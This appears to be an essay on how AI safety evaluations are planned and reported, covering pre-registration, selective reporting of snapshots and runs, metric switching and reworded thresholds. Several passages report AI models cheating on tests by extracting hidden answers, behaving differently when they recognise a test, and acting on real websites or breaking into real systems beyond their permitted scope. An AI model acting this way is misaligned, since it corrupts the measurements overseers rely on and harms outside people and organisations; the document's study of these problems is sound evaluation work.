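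In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) cover deviations more directly. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a long checklist that includes the item "Record protocol deviations from pre-run plans". Under this item, testers should report which deviations occurred and how they timestamped and justified them. This is close to CONSORT's item on changes after a trial begins. A separate item covers the plan itself, including the thresholds and decision rules testers set in advance and the deviations they would allow.

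The online cards based on this checklist omit the item on deviations. The software behind them gathers published information on 5,816 models. Ghosh and colleagues included only items likely to appear in published material, and left plans, pilots and changes during a run to linked pre-registration systems, because few evaluators have adopted reporting tools that require a lot of new information from them. A reader of one of these cards will therefore find out about deviations only if the testers also registered a plan somewhere else.

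### Hard cases

Testers can plan part of open-ended red teaming, even though they choose each attempt based on the last. AISI distinguishes two approaches. In scenario-based probing, testers check whether the model will help with specified steps, such as those of a particular crime. They can register the list of scenarios, and dropping one is then a deviation. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad aim, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model can get. They can't list these attempts beforehand, so switching tactics is part of the method.

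A team can register the number of testers and hours, the model version, the safeguards in place, the rule for stopping and how it will grade its findings. Suppose ten testers were each meant to spend 20 hours but could spend only eight. A report that they "found no serious weakness" then rests on 80 hours of work instead of 200, and readers can give it less weight.

PREP-Eval includes an example plan for red-teaming GPT-3. The plan's target is to find varied prompts that raise the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70%. It provides for at least two human judgements on each of 20,000 statements but does not specify the prompts. Carro and colleagues reconstructed the plan from a published study, so it illustrates what a red-teaming plan could contain but not how well a team would follow one.

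In PREP-Eval, pilots, or small trial runs, come after registration, so any change they lead to alters the registered plan. If the team records the change before the main run, it is an amendment, but readers still need to know what the pilot revealed. Suppose a team tries 20 of 200 questions on the release version of a model, finds that its tools keep timing out, and doubles the time limit. The team can then report results on the other 180 questions, which the model has not yet attempted.

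Suppose the model scored 29% in the pilot and the team then raised the alarm level from 22.1% to 31%. Setting the 20 questions aside would not help, because the team already had a rough idea of the full score. The change would count as an amendment, but it would deserve as much suspicion as a change made after the main run. Running the pilot on an older model would avoid much of this problem, though it might miss faults that affect only the new model.

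A team undermines pre-registration most when it registers its plan after seeing its first results. Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration". Their main defence is to let reviewers demand changes to the plan, because a team that has already finished the work cannot make even minor changes without starting again. This is a strong deterrent when data collection takes months, but a weaker one when a developer can rerun a benchmark overnight, since the developer could accept the changes and still have a good idea of the result.

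A time-stamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that no results existed by then. Outside evaluators can compare that date with the day they first had access to the model. Developers have no equivalent date, because they test snapshots throughout training. Carro and colleagues suggest that developers specify at the outset which tests they will use to track progress and which they will save for the finished model. The first run of a saved test could then mark the start of the evaluation, as enrolling the first participant does in a clinical trial.

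A plan registered after a developer has seen some results can still be useful if it lists those results and sets out the remaining work. Readers should not treat the choice of tests as independent of the early results, but they can hold the developer to the plan from then on.

### Fixing a plan without publishing it

Some plans are too dangerous to publish in full. A plan for a biological test might list the steps in making a weapon that most people can't complete, and a plan for testing safeguards might describe ways around them. The team can often publish the number of runs, the thresholds and the analysis while withholding the tasks. It then needs a way to show later that the withheld parts did not change.

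A developer could deposit the full plan with a trusted party, such as a government AI institute, before testing begins. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers share hazardous details in model reports with an independent party and include a statement from that party in the report. The party holding the plan could compare it with the finished report and state, for example, that the developer had run 11 of 12 planned tests, without revealing the tasks. It would need relevant expertise, secure storage and the freedom to publish an unwelcome statement. Carro and colleagues leave open who should hold registrations and how to handle hazardous or proprietary information.

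A cryptographic commitment requires less trust, and Ghosh and colleagues mention it as an option for private pre-registrations. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

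To commit to a plan *p*, the team generates a long random number *r*, joins it to the plan and computes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *p*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The team publishes *c* somewhere that records the date independently, and keeps *r* and *p* secret. After testing, it gives both to the public or to an inspector, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches *c*, the plan is the one the team had on that date.

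The random number stops people from guessing the plan. Without it, a reader who knew everything except an alarm level in whole percentage points could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matched.

A developer could still cheat by committing to three plans, with alarm levels of 20%, 30% and 40%, and later revealing only the one that made its model look safe. A public register could prevent this by allowing one commitment per evaluation, or by listing every commitment under the model's name so that readers could see which plans the developer never revealed. The developer might instead refuse to reveal any plan. If it had also deposited the plan, the body holding it could still report that a planned test was missing. That body could check that its copy matched the published string, which would prevent arguments about which draft was final.

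Neither method can show whether the developer had already run the tests when it filed the plan. Ghosh and colleagues' checklist includes a separate question about whether the testers ran the evaluation on any earlier model versions without reporting it.

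## Models, runs and analyses left out of the report

A report can leave out a model snapshot the testers tried, a run they discarded as faulty, or an analysis they planned or completed. The reason is often innocent. The developer may have since trained a better snapshot, a server may have crashed during the run, or the analysis may have looked uninteresting. But readers can't judge the reason unless they know something was left out.

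Skipping an evaluation is a separate problem from omitting its results, because there is no result to hide. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it held no expert red-teaming sessions on biological weapons and ran no trials with human participants, because the model was less capable than others it had already assessed. For automated AI research, Anthropic reports only the tasks with no maximum score and the one other task that still distinguishes between recent models. It explains this selection but doesn't make clear whether it ran the remaining tasks on Sonnet 5 and left out the scores or never ran them.

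Often the reader can't tell whether a missing analysis was ever run. Claude Mythos 5.2's card includes a measure of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Anthropic may have made an estimate and withheld it, which would be a dropped analysis, or it may never have tried, which would be a gap in the testing and need a different remedy.

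### What selection does to a score

Suppose a developer tests five snapshots that are equally capable, each with a true score of 50%. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, which is about what a test of 100 questions gives. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest and highest of *n* scores will on average be

*μ* − *c*ₙ*σ* and *μ* + *c*ₙ*σ*,

where *μ* is the true score, *σ* is the standard error and *c*ₙ is a number that grows slowly with *n*.

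| Snapshots tested | *c*ₙ | Expected lowest score | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 47% | 53% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 42% | 58% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 40% | 60% |

If a developer tested five snapshots of a model whose true score is 50% and published only the lowest score, it would report about 44%. If the alarm level were 45%, a single snapshot would score below it by chance 16% of the time, but the lowest of five would do so 58% of the time.

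The effect is smaller if all the snapshots answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers all five scores. It is larger if the snapshots differ in ability, because the lowest score then reflects a real difference in ability as well as bad luck.

Reporting the highest score, 56%, overstates the danger on a dangerous-capability test but overstates the model's safety on a refusal test. A cautious developer would therefore report the highest capability score and either report the lowest refusal score or test refusals only on the version it releases.

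Readers also need to know how many snapshots there were. If a developer reports the best of two snapshots for one model and the best of ten for its successor, the expected score rises from 53% to 58% even if the two models are equally capable.

### Which snapshot the score belongs to

Anthropic's rules for Claude Sonnet 5 suit both its automated chemical and biological tests and its refusal tests. Anthropic uses the highest score across snapshots only for the chemical and biological tests. Unless the system card specifies otherwise, other results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, so the refusal scores describe the version that people will use.

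This affects how to read Sonnet 5's score on the long virology task, which was 0.79, just below the benchmark of 0.80. Chance tends to push up the highest of several scores, so 0.79 is more reassuring as a maximum than it would be as the score of a single snapshot. How much more reassuring depends on the number of snapshots, which Anthropic gives only as "multiple".

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September 2026, is harder to follow. Anthropic first attributes all the evaluations in its section on catastrophic risks to the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that refusals had lowered performance on some biological tests, so several scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Using that snapshot was sensible, but the text reporting Mythos 5.1's score of 0.81 on the task where Sonnet 5 scored 0.79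 doesn't identify which snapshot was tested.

Outside evaluators may have access only to an early version of a model. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release, and names the tested snapshot as "Model 3 Early". Readers can then allow for any changes Anthropic made afterwards.

A report can also mislead if it gives results for a model only with safeguards or only without them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that readers need both. A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it might be safe to offer through a monitored service and unsafe to release for anyone to download and modify.

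When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports, OpenAI had published both sets of results for its o1 model. Google had reported dangerous-capability results only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for its weapons tests and had not reported how the safeguarded versions performed. Meta had publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that didn't identify the version. These findings are now out of date, as Sonnet 5's card shows, but they illustrate that when a report omits a version, readers can't tell whether the developer tested it and kept the results private or never tested it.

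### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best evidence on unreported variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by popularity and does not test their safety. Visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. Ignoring ties, a chatbot with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

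Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of two million contests covering 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to look for models that were not yet public. They found that some developers tested many variants anonymously and could choose which score to publish. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

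Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They also tested the effect of private variants directly by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

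The simulation by Singh and colleagues is less convincing. They put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. By the formula above, the larger estimate requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the smaller one only about 27. The size of the effect therefore depends mostly on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

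The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, made much the same objection in its reply, saying that the spread in the original simulation was arbitrary and not based on real leaderboard data. In its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and it faded as new votes came in. Arena also denied that the policy was secret or favoured large companies, saying it had published its rules in March 2024 and let any developer submit variants if there was capacity. It argued that the difference between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped.

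Arena is right that a 17-point gap could be noise. The reported margins were about 21 points either way, and if these are 95% intervals, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from this noise. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above its true level until new votes corrected it. The evidence supports a modest, temporary advantage from chance alone, but not a general gain of 100 points.

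New votes can't correct for a variant that really is better at winning votes but differs from the product people can use. In April 2025, the operator said that Meta should have made clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the same statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operator promised to add the publicly released version of the model and tighten its own rules.

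Arena has since changed several of them. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, a model that developers tested privately before release keeps a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough new votes. A developer that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena will remove the model if they differ. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it to avoid a bad score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and has logged changes to its methods since July 2025.

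Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every score, including those of private variants. They also suggested a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants if capacity allows, receive the scores privately and withdraw a variant during testing. The new rules address much of the score inflation, but the number of unreported attempts remains unknown.

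Safety testers could collect new data after selecting a model. Suppose a developer has five equally good snapshots, each with an expected score of 50% on a refusal test, and releases the one that scores highest. The winner's expected score on that test is 56%, but if the developer tests it again on new questions, its expected score is 50%. Choosing the best snapshot is a normal part of building a model, but it would be a mistake to publish the score used to select it as an unbiased measure of how well it refuses.

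### Analyses that go unpublished

Analyses are even easier to leave out than snapshots, because trying another one takes little work once the data exist. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how far results can vary. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number seen earlier, under 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question content, outlier treatment and other choices.

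The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that all showed anchoring and present their agreement as evidence that the finding was robust, without mentioning the combinations that disagreed. This example probably overstates the problem for most capability tests, because a published benchmark fixes the questions and scoring. Vaccaro makes a similar point about ordinary benchmarks. A developer has much more freedom when it runs its own audit of a model's behaviour with prompts written for that audit.

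Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers would disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. They would also decide in advance how to treat refusals and malformed answers. Trying fifteen prompts is not misconduct, and may be good elicitation on a capability test. But choosing a prompt because it made the model refuse more often would bias a safety result, even if the testers then followed their plan exactly.

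### When a run should be thrown out

Some runs should not count towards a score. A task may be so broken that no correct answer can pass, or a server may crash before the model finishes. The model may have seen a question and its answer in training (contamination), or it may cheat by exploiting a fault in the test. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly need to consider such loopholes, because models may have learned to exploit them during training.

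Suppose a team runs a hacking test 100 times, with an alarm level of 50%. Ten runs crash and six use a broken task. In another eight, the model passes by cheating. Of the 76 remaining runs, 40 succeed.

| Rule | Successes | Runs counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every run and count cheating as failure | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Exclude crashes and broken tasks, and count cheating as failure | 40 | 84 | 48% |
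| Exclude crashes, broken tasks and cheating | 40 | 76 | 53% |
| Exclude crashes and broken tasks, and count cheating as success | 48 | 84 | 57% |

Most of these rules are defensible. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model completed the task as set. Excluding cheating runs makes sense if they reveal nothing about whether the model could have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as success could make sense if a real attacker could use the same trick. But a team that chooses a rule after seeing the results can choose whether its model falls above or below the alarm level.

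The result can depend on which runs the team inspects, as well as on when it writes the exclusion rule. Suppose another 100 runs produce 50 successes and 50 failures, and ten of each are invalid. Removing all the invalid runs leaves 40 successes in 80 runs, or 50%. If the team is surprised by the successes and inspects only those, it removes ten successes but keeps ten invalid failures, and reports 44%. A team that inspected only the failures would report 56%, even if both teams applied the same written rule honestly to every run they inspected. The plan should therefore specify which runs the team will inspect, and ideally the people deciding on exclusions should not know how a run scored.

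Crashes may not be random. If a server runs out of memory mainly during long, ambitious attempts, excluding the crashes removes the runs in which the model might have achieved the most. Repeating the crashed runs is usually better, as long as the team repeats all of them. If a task is broken, the team should also remove it from the results of earlier models before comparing models.

An exclusion rule set in advance does not always settle what to leave out, as METR found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

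| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which partly explains why the interval is so wide. METR published all three estimates and did not consider any of them a robust measurement. If it had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, it would have followed its usual rule but given readers far too much confidence in the result. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

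### A flow diagram for runs

Evaluators can adapt the CONSORT flow diagram, which shows what happened to every participant in a trial, to show what happened to every run. The table below extends the hacking test example to three versions of the model. The team excludes runs with crashes or broken tasks from the analysis and counts cheating as failure.

| | Early snapshot | Released snapshot | Helpful-only version |
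|---|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Excluded because of a crash | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| Excluded because of a broken task | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Runs analysed | 92 | 84 | 70 |
| Cheating runs, counted as failures | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Successes | 41 | 40 | 38 |
| Score | 45% | 48% | 54% |

A report on the released snapshot alone would give a score of 48%, below the alarm level of 50%. The full table shows that the helpful-only version scored above it, and also that nearly a quarter of that version's runs crashed. Readers can work out how much those crashes might matter. If *s* of the *n* analysed runs succeeded and *m* runs crashed, the score with the crashed runs included would lie between

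*s* / (*n* + *m*) and (*s* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*).

The lower figure is the result if every crashed run had failed, and the higher figure is the result if every crashed run had succeeded. For the helpful-only version, the range is 40% to 66%, so the crashes could have changed whether it was above or below the alarm level. For the early snapshot, which had two crashes, the range is 44% to 46%. The team would do well to repeat the helpful-only version's 24 crashed runs before drawing a conclusion.

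Unlike a trial participant, a run can be repeated many times, so the diagram should show repeats separately and keep the original crashed run in the count. The team also has to decide when a run counts as started. If it leaves out pilots and runs that someone stopped early, a snapshot that did badly in its first twenty attempts could disappear from the diagram. Counting runs from the logs is safer than asking staff to remember what they tried.

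The diagram doesn't show missing analyses, so the team can also list its planned analyses and mark each one as published, completed but unpublished, or not done. If a result is too hazardous to publish, the list can still show that it exists.

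## Changed metrics, test conditions and thresholds

An evaluator can account for every run and still change the verdict by changing how it scores or judges the runs. Medical researchers call this outcome switching, and the COMPare project found undeclared examples in most of the trials it checked. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator might plan to score one attempt per task and then report the best of five. It might also change the grader, revise the task set, give the model a different budget for tools, or compare the same score with a reworded threshold.

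### One data set under four metrics

Suppose a team gives a model ten hacking tasks, allows five attempts at each, and sets an alarm threshold of 50%. The model solves two tasks five times, one task four times, one three times, one twice, and two once each. It never solves the other three.

| Metric | Calculation | Score | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 21 of 50 | 42% | Below |
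| Tasks solved at least once | 7 of 10 | 70% | Above |
| Tasks solved on most attempts | 4 of 10 | 40% | Below |
| Tasks solved every time | 2 of 10 | 20% | Below |

The right metric depends on the attacker. Someone who can see whether an attack worked and try again needs only one success, so 70% is the relevant figure. The average of 42% is more relevant for someone who gets a single chance before the defenders notice. A team that chose the average for this reason before testing would be right to report 42%, but the same number could come from a team that planned to count any success, saw 70% and switched to the average. If the report gives the number of successes on each task, readers can calculate all four scores.

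### Choosing among several metrics

Suppose a model really is dangerous, but each metric has a 10% chance of giving a reassuring result by luck. If a team calculates five independent metrics, the chance that at least one is reassuring is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%.

With ten metrics, the chance that at least one gives a reassuring result is 65%. A team that can choose its metric after seeing the results will therefore often find a reassuring one, and may sincerely believe it is the best metric.

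If each of five metrics has a 10% chance of giving a lucky result, the chance that at least one does depends on how the metrics are related. Metrics calculated from the same runs tend to rise and fall together, which usually makes this chance smaller than it would be if they were independent. It would be 10% if the five always agreed. It can't be more than 50%, which would require that no two metrics ever gave lucky results at once.

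Naming one main metric before testing keeps the chance of a reassuring result by luck at 10%. A team that wants to rely on any of the five can instead set a stricter standard for each. If each metric has a 2% chance of giving a reassuring result by luck, the chance that at least one does is just under 10%. A cautious team could also treat the model as dangerous if any metric gives an alarming result, though this would produce more false alarms.

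Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a metric that the company added after seeing a result. Its case on biological weapons depended on Opus 4.8 being no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had tested more thoroughly. In an RNA task that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, models predict how well RNA sequences will work, and the score measures how closely the predicted ranking matches the true one. A perfect match scores 1 and a random order scores about 0. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview scored 0.768.

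Anthropic then added a score covering only the top 5% of sequences. On this metric, Mythos Preview led by 0.214 to −0.029. Anthropic explained that a designer would make only the best candidates, so the order at the top matters most. That would be a good reason whichever model the new score favoured. Anthropic also published the old score and continued to use it for its benchmarks of notable capability.

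The card gives two explanations for the change. In the description of the test, Anthropic says the new metrics distinguish better between recent models. In the discussion of the results, it presents the new score as a response to Opus 4.8's lead on the old one. If the lead prompted the change, the new score deserves less weight than one chosen beforehand. The new score also uses far fewer sequences, so chance affects it more. Still, Opus 4.8's lead was tiny, and Mythos Preview did better at designing new sequences on the old metric too, so Anthropic's conclusion does not depend heavily on the new score.

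Anthropic reports a different grader problem in the same card. In a test of evading DNA synthesis screening, the grading script credited Opus 4.8 with success for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview with none. Anthropic believes the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. It had left the test unchanged from earlier cards, which normally makes scores easier to compare, but not when the grader is faulty. Anthropic says it does not rely on this test for threshold decisions. If it did, it could correct the script, regrade both models' saved outputs, and publish the old and new scores.

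### The reworded threshold for novel weapons

The Opus 4.8 card also reports a change to CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, two days before the card's date, reworded the threshold. Anthropic had published its two previous cards, for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, under version 3.1. The Opus 4.8 card gives both wordings and calls the change "a clarification of the intent" of the earlier wording.

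| Question | Old wording (version 3.1) | New wording (version 3.3) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the model do? | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | Harder to cross |
| Whom does it help? | Threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", such as recent PhDs with millions of dollars | Mixed |
| With how much of the work? | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process, from design to deployment | Harder to cross if partial help used to count |
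| How destructive is the weapon? | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
| Compared with what? | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Settles an open point |

The second row has a mixed effect because a richer team needs less help from the model, while a team without leading experts needs more.

Some models would cross only one of the two thresholds. A model would cross only the old threshold if it helped an expert team develop a weapon far worse than COVID-19 in half the time, but the team still needed its own specialists. Another model would cross only the new one if it replaced the specialist that a team of recent graduates lacked, and so let them make a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19.

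The change is therefore a revision rather than a "clarification", because "far beyond" COVID-19 cannot be read as "comparable to" it. Anthropic's own policy page says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The page also describes a real clarification, made in April 2026, to the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold had referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which could have meant either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

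Some evidence suggests that Anthropic already had something like the new wording in mind. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's card, describes CB-2 as requiring a model to work at the level of a world-leading expert or a top research team, which is closer to replacing a specialist than to the phrase "significantly help".

Anthropic also claims that its earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would show that the model has not crossed the new one either. Readers can check this against Anthropic's arguments about Mythos Preview.

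One argument was that the model had poor scientific judgement. According to the notes, it over-engineered its experiments and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones. This argument is stronger under the new wording than under the old one. A model with those weaknesses can't stand in for a leading specialist, but an expert team could supply the judgement itself and still get significant help from the model.

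Another argument came from a trial in which people used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. No participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible and heavily improved by the model's help. This result applies to both thresholds if the graders rejected plans because no team could carry them out, but it is weaker evidence about the COVID-scale weapons that the new wording includes if they rejected some for not being destructive enough.

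Anthropic's claim is plausible for Mythos Preview, and also for Opus 4.8 if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied on that comparison and did not run new expert red-teaming or trials with human participants.

However, an argument that a model falls short of the new threshold may not show that it falls short of the old one. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic is uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have expertise. This uncertainty bears directly on whether the model has crossed the old threshold, which mentions expert-backed teams, but matters much less under the new wording. Anthropic had reported the same uncertainty about Mythos Preview and concluded that the model had not crossed the old threshold, so the rewording probably did not decide the outcome for Opus 4.8, though it could for a later model.

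Without running new tests, Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by giving a separate verdict on Opus 4.8 under each wording.

In November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a METR investigation of the company to argue that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation. The conclusion could be different if the threshold were about researchers' productivity, as some readers had understood it before April, rather than progress, which also depends on computing power.

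### When a test wears out

When a test no longer measures what it was designed to measure, keeping it can mislead readers more than replacing it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives detailed reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real open-source projects. For each problem, a model must write a code change, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI tracks software engineering ability as part of its safety framework, so the quality of such tests affects its safety assessments as well as its marketing.

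OpenAI found two faults. First, many of the automatic tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. For example, some tests required specific function names or checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

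The second fault was contamination. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the wording for some problems, so the models had probably seen those problems in training. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

These faults push the score in opposite directions. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a model that solved every problem except those would score about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. But the 31 suspicious successes alone account for six percentage points, so no simple correction would make an old score reliable.

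OpenAI's audit looked for bad tests only among problems that a model had often failed, so it could have missed tests that accept wrong answers among the rest. But the evidence of contamination covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and any developer could check it. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The research group Epoch AI has kept the older benchmark on its website, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". The page also notes that in February 2026 Epoch significantly upgraded the software it uses to run models on the benchmark.

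METR replaced tasks because they had become too easy. In a progress report, METR (2025) said that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR could hardly distinguish the model from a much stronger one because there were so few tasks it could not do.

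*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's results on new, harder tasks, some of which are also more open-ended. In one task, mentioned in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff did not consider any of them useful. Human judgement replaces automatic scoring on a task like this, so the scoring method changes along with the task set.

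Developers should take particular care when they retire a dangerous-capability test that has become too easy, because passing it was supposed to be a warning. Recent Claude models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic stopped reporting these tasks and said it would focus on more direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research. This is reasonable, since the tasks could no longer distinguish between strong models. But Anthropic had written in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a developer's models pass an objective test but don't pass the more subjective assessment that replaces it, the developer should at least keep reporting the last objective scores.

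### Changes to the test environment

An evaluator may need to change test conditions that are causing harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites without permission. For example, it submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. US government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency involved.

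Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test, as was its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

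Harm to outsiders is a good reason to change test conditions, and delaying the change to finish a series of comparable measurements would have been indefensible. But the change affects the scores. A model without access to the live web may do worse on a capability test because it can't look things up, which makes it look less dangerous. It also can't submit a form on a real website, so it may look better behaved than an older model that could.

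Suppose an older model acted on real websites without permission in four of 100 runs, and a new model tested offline did so in none. The missing connection might explain the entire difference. Giving the new model internet access would test this but recreate the danger. It would be safer to run the older model offline, with simulated websites, and count how often each model attempts an unauthorised action. If the older model still does so in four runs and the new one in none, that is some evidence that the new model behaves better, but if neither does, the change of environment may explain the whole improvement.

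Test conditions can also differ from the plan without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four hacking tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of affected tests, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Because the testers believed the model was offline, readers of the original results would have believed it too. Testers should record the conditions shown in each run's logs as well as those in the plan.

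### Measuring the old way and the new way

The best way to show the effect of a change is to test at least one model under both the old and new methods. If the model scores 40% on the old version and 48% on the new one, readers can see that the change itself may add about eight points and avoid mistaking a similar rise in the next model's score for progress. Testing two or three models of different strengths is better, because a change can affect strong and weak models differently.

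METR (2026) did this thoroughly in January 2026, in an earlier update to its time horizons. It enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15, and it revised 53 others. At the same time, it moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects, METR ran three models under all four combinations of task set and software. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

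| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate barely changed. The new tasks raised o3's estimate with either software and lowered GPT-4o's, so no single factor converts old estimates into new ones. The switch to Inspect lowered o3's estimate on the old tasks but made almost no difference on the new ones. Some of these differences are noise, and METR's intervals for the estimates are wide, but METR concluded that the change of tasks mattered more than the change of software.

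The change also shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, partly because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A reader who saw only the new estimates might have concluded that AI progress had accelerated.

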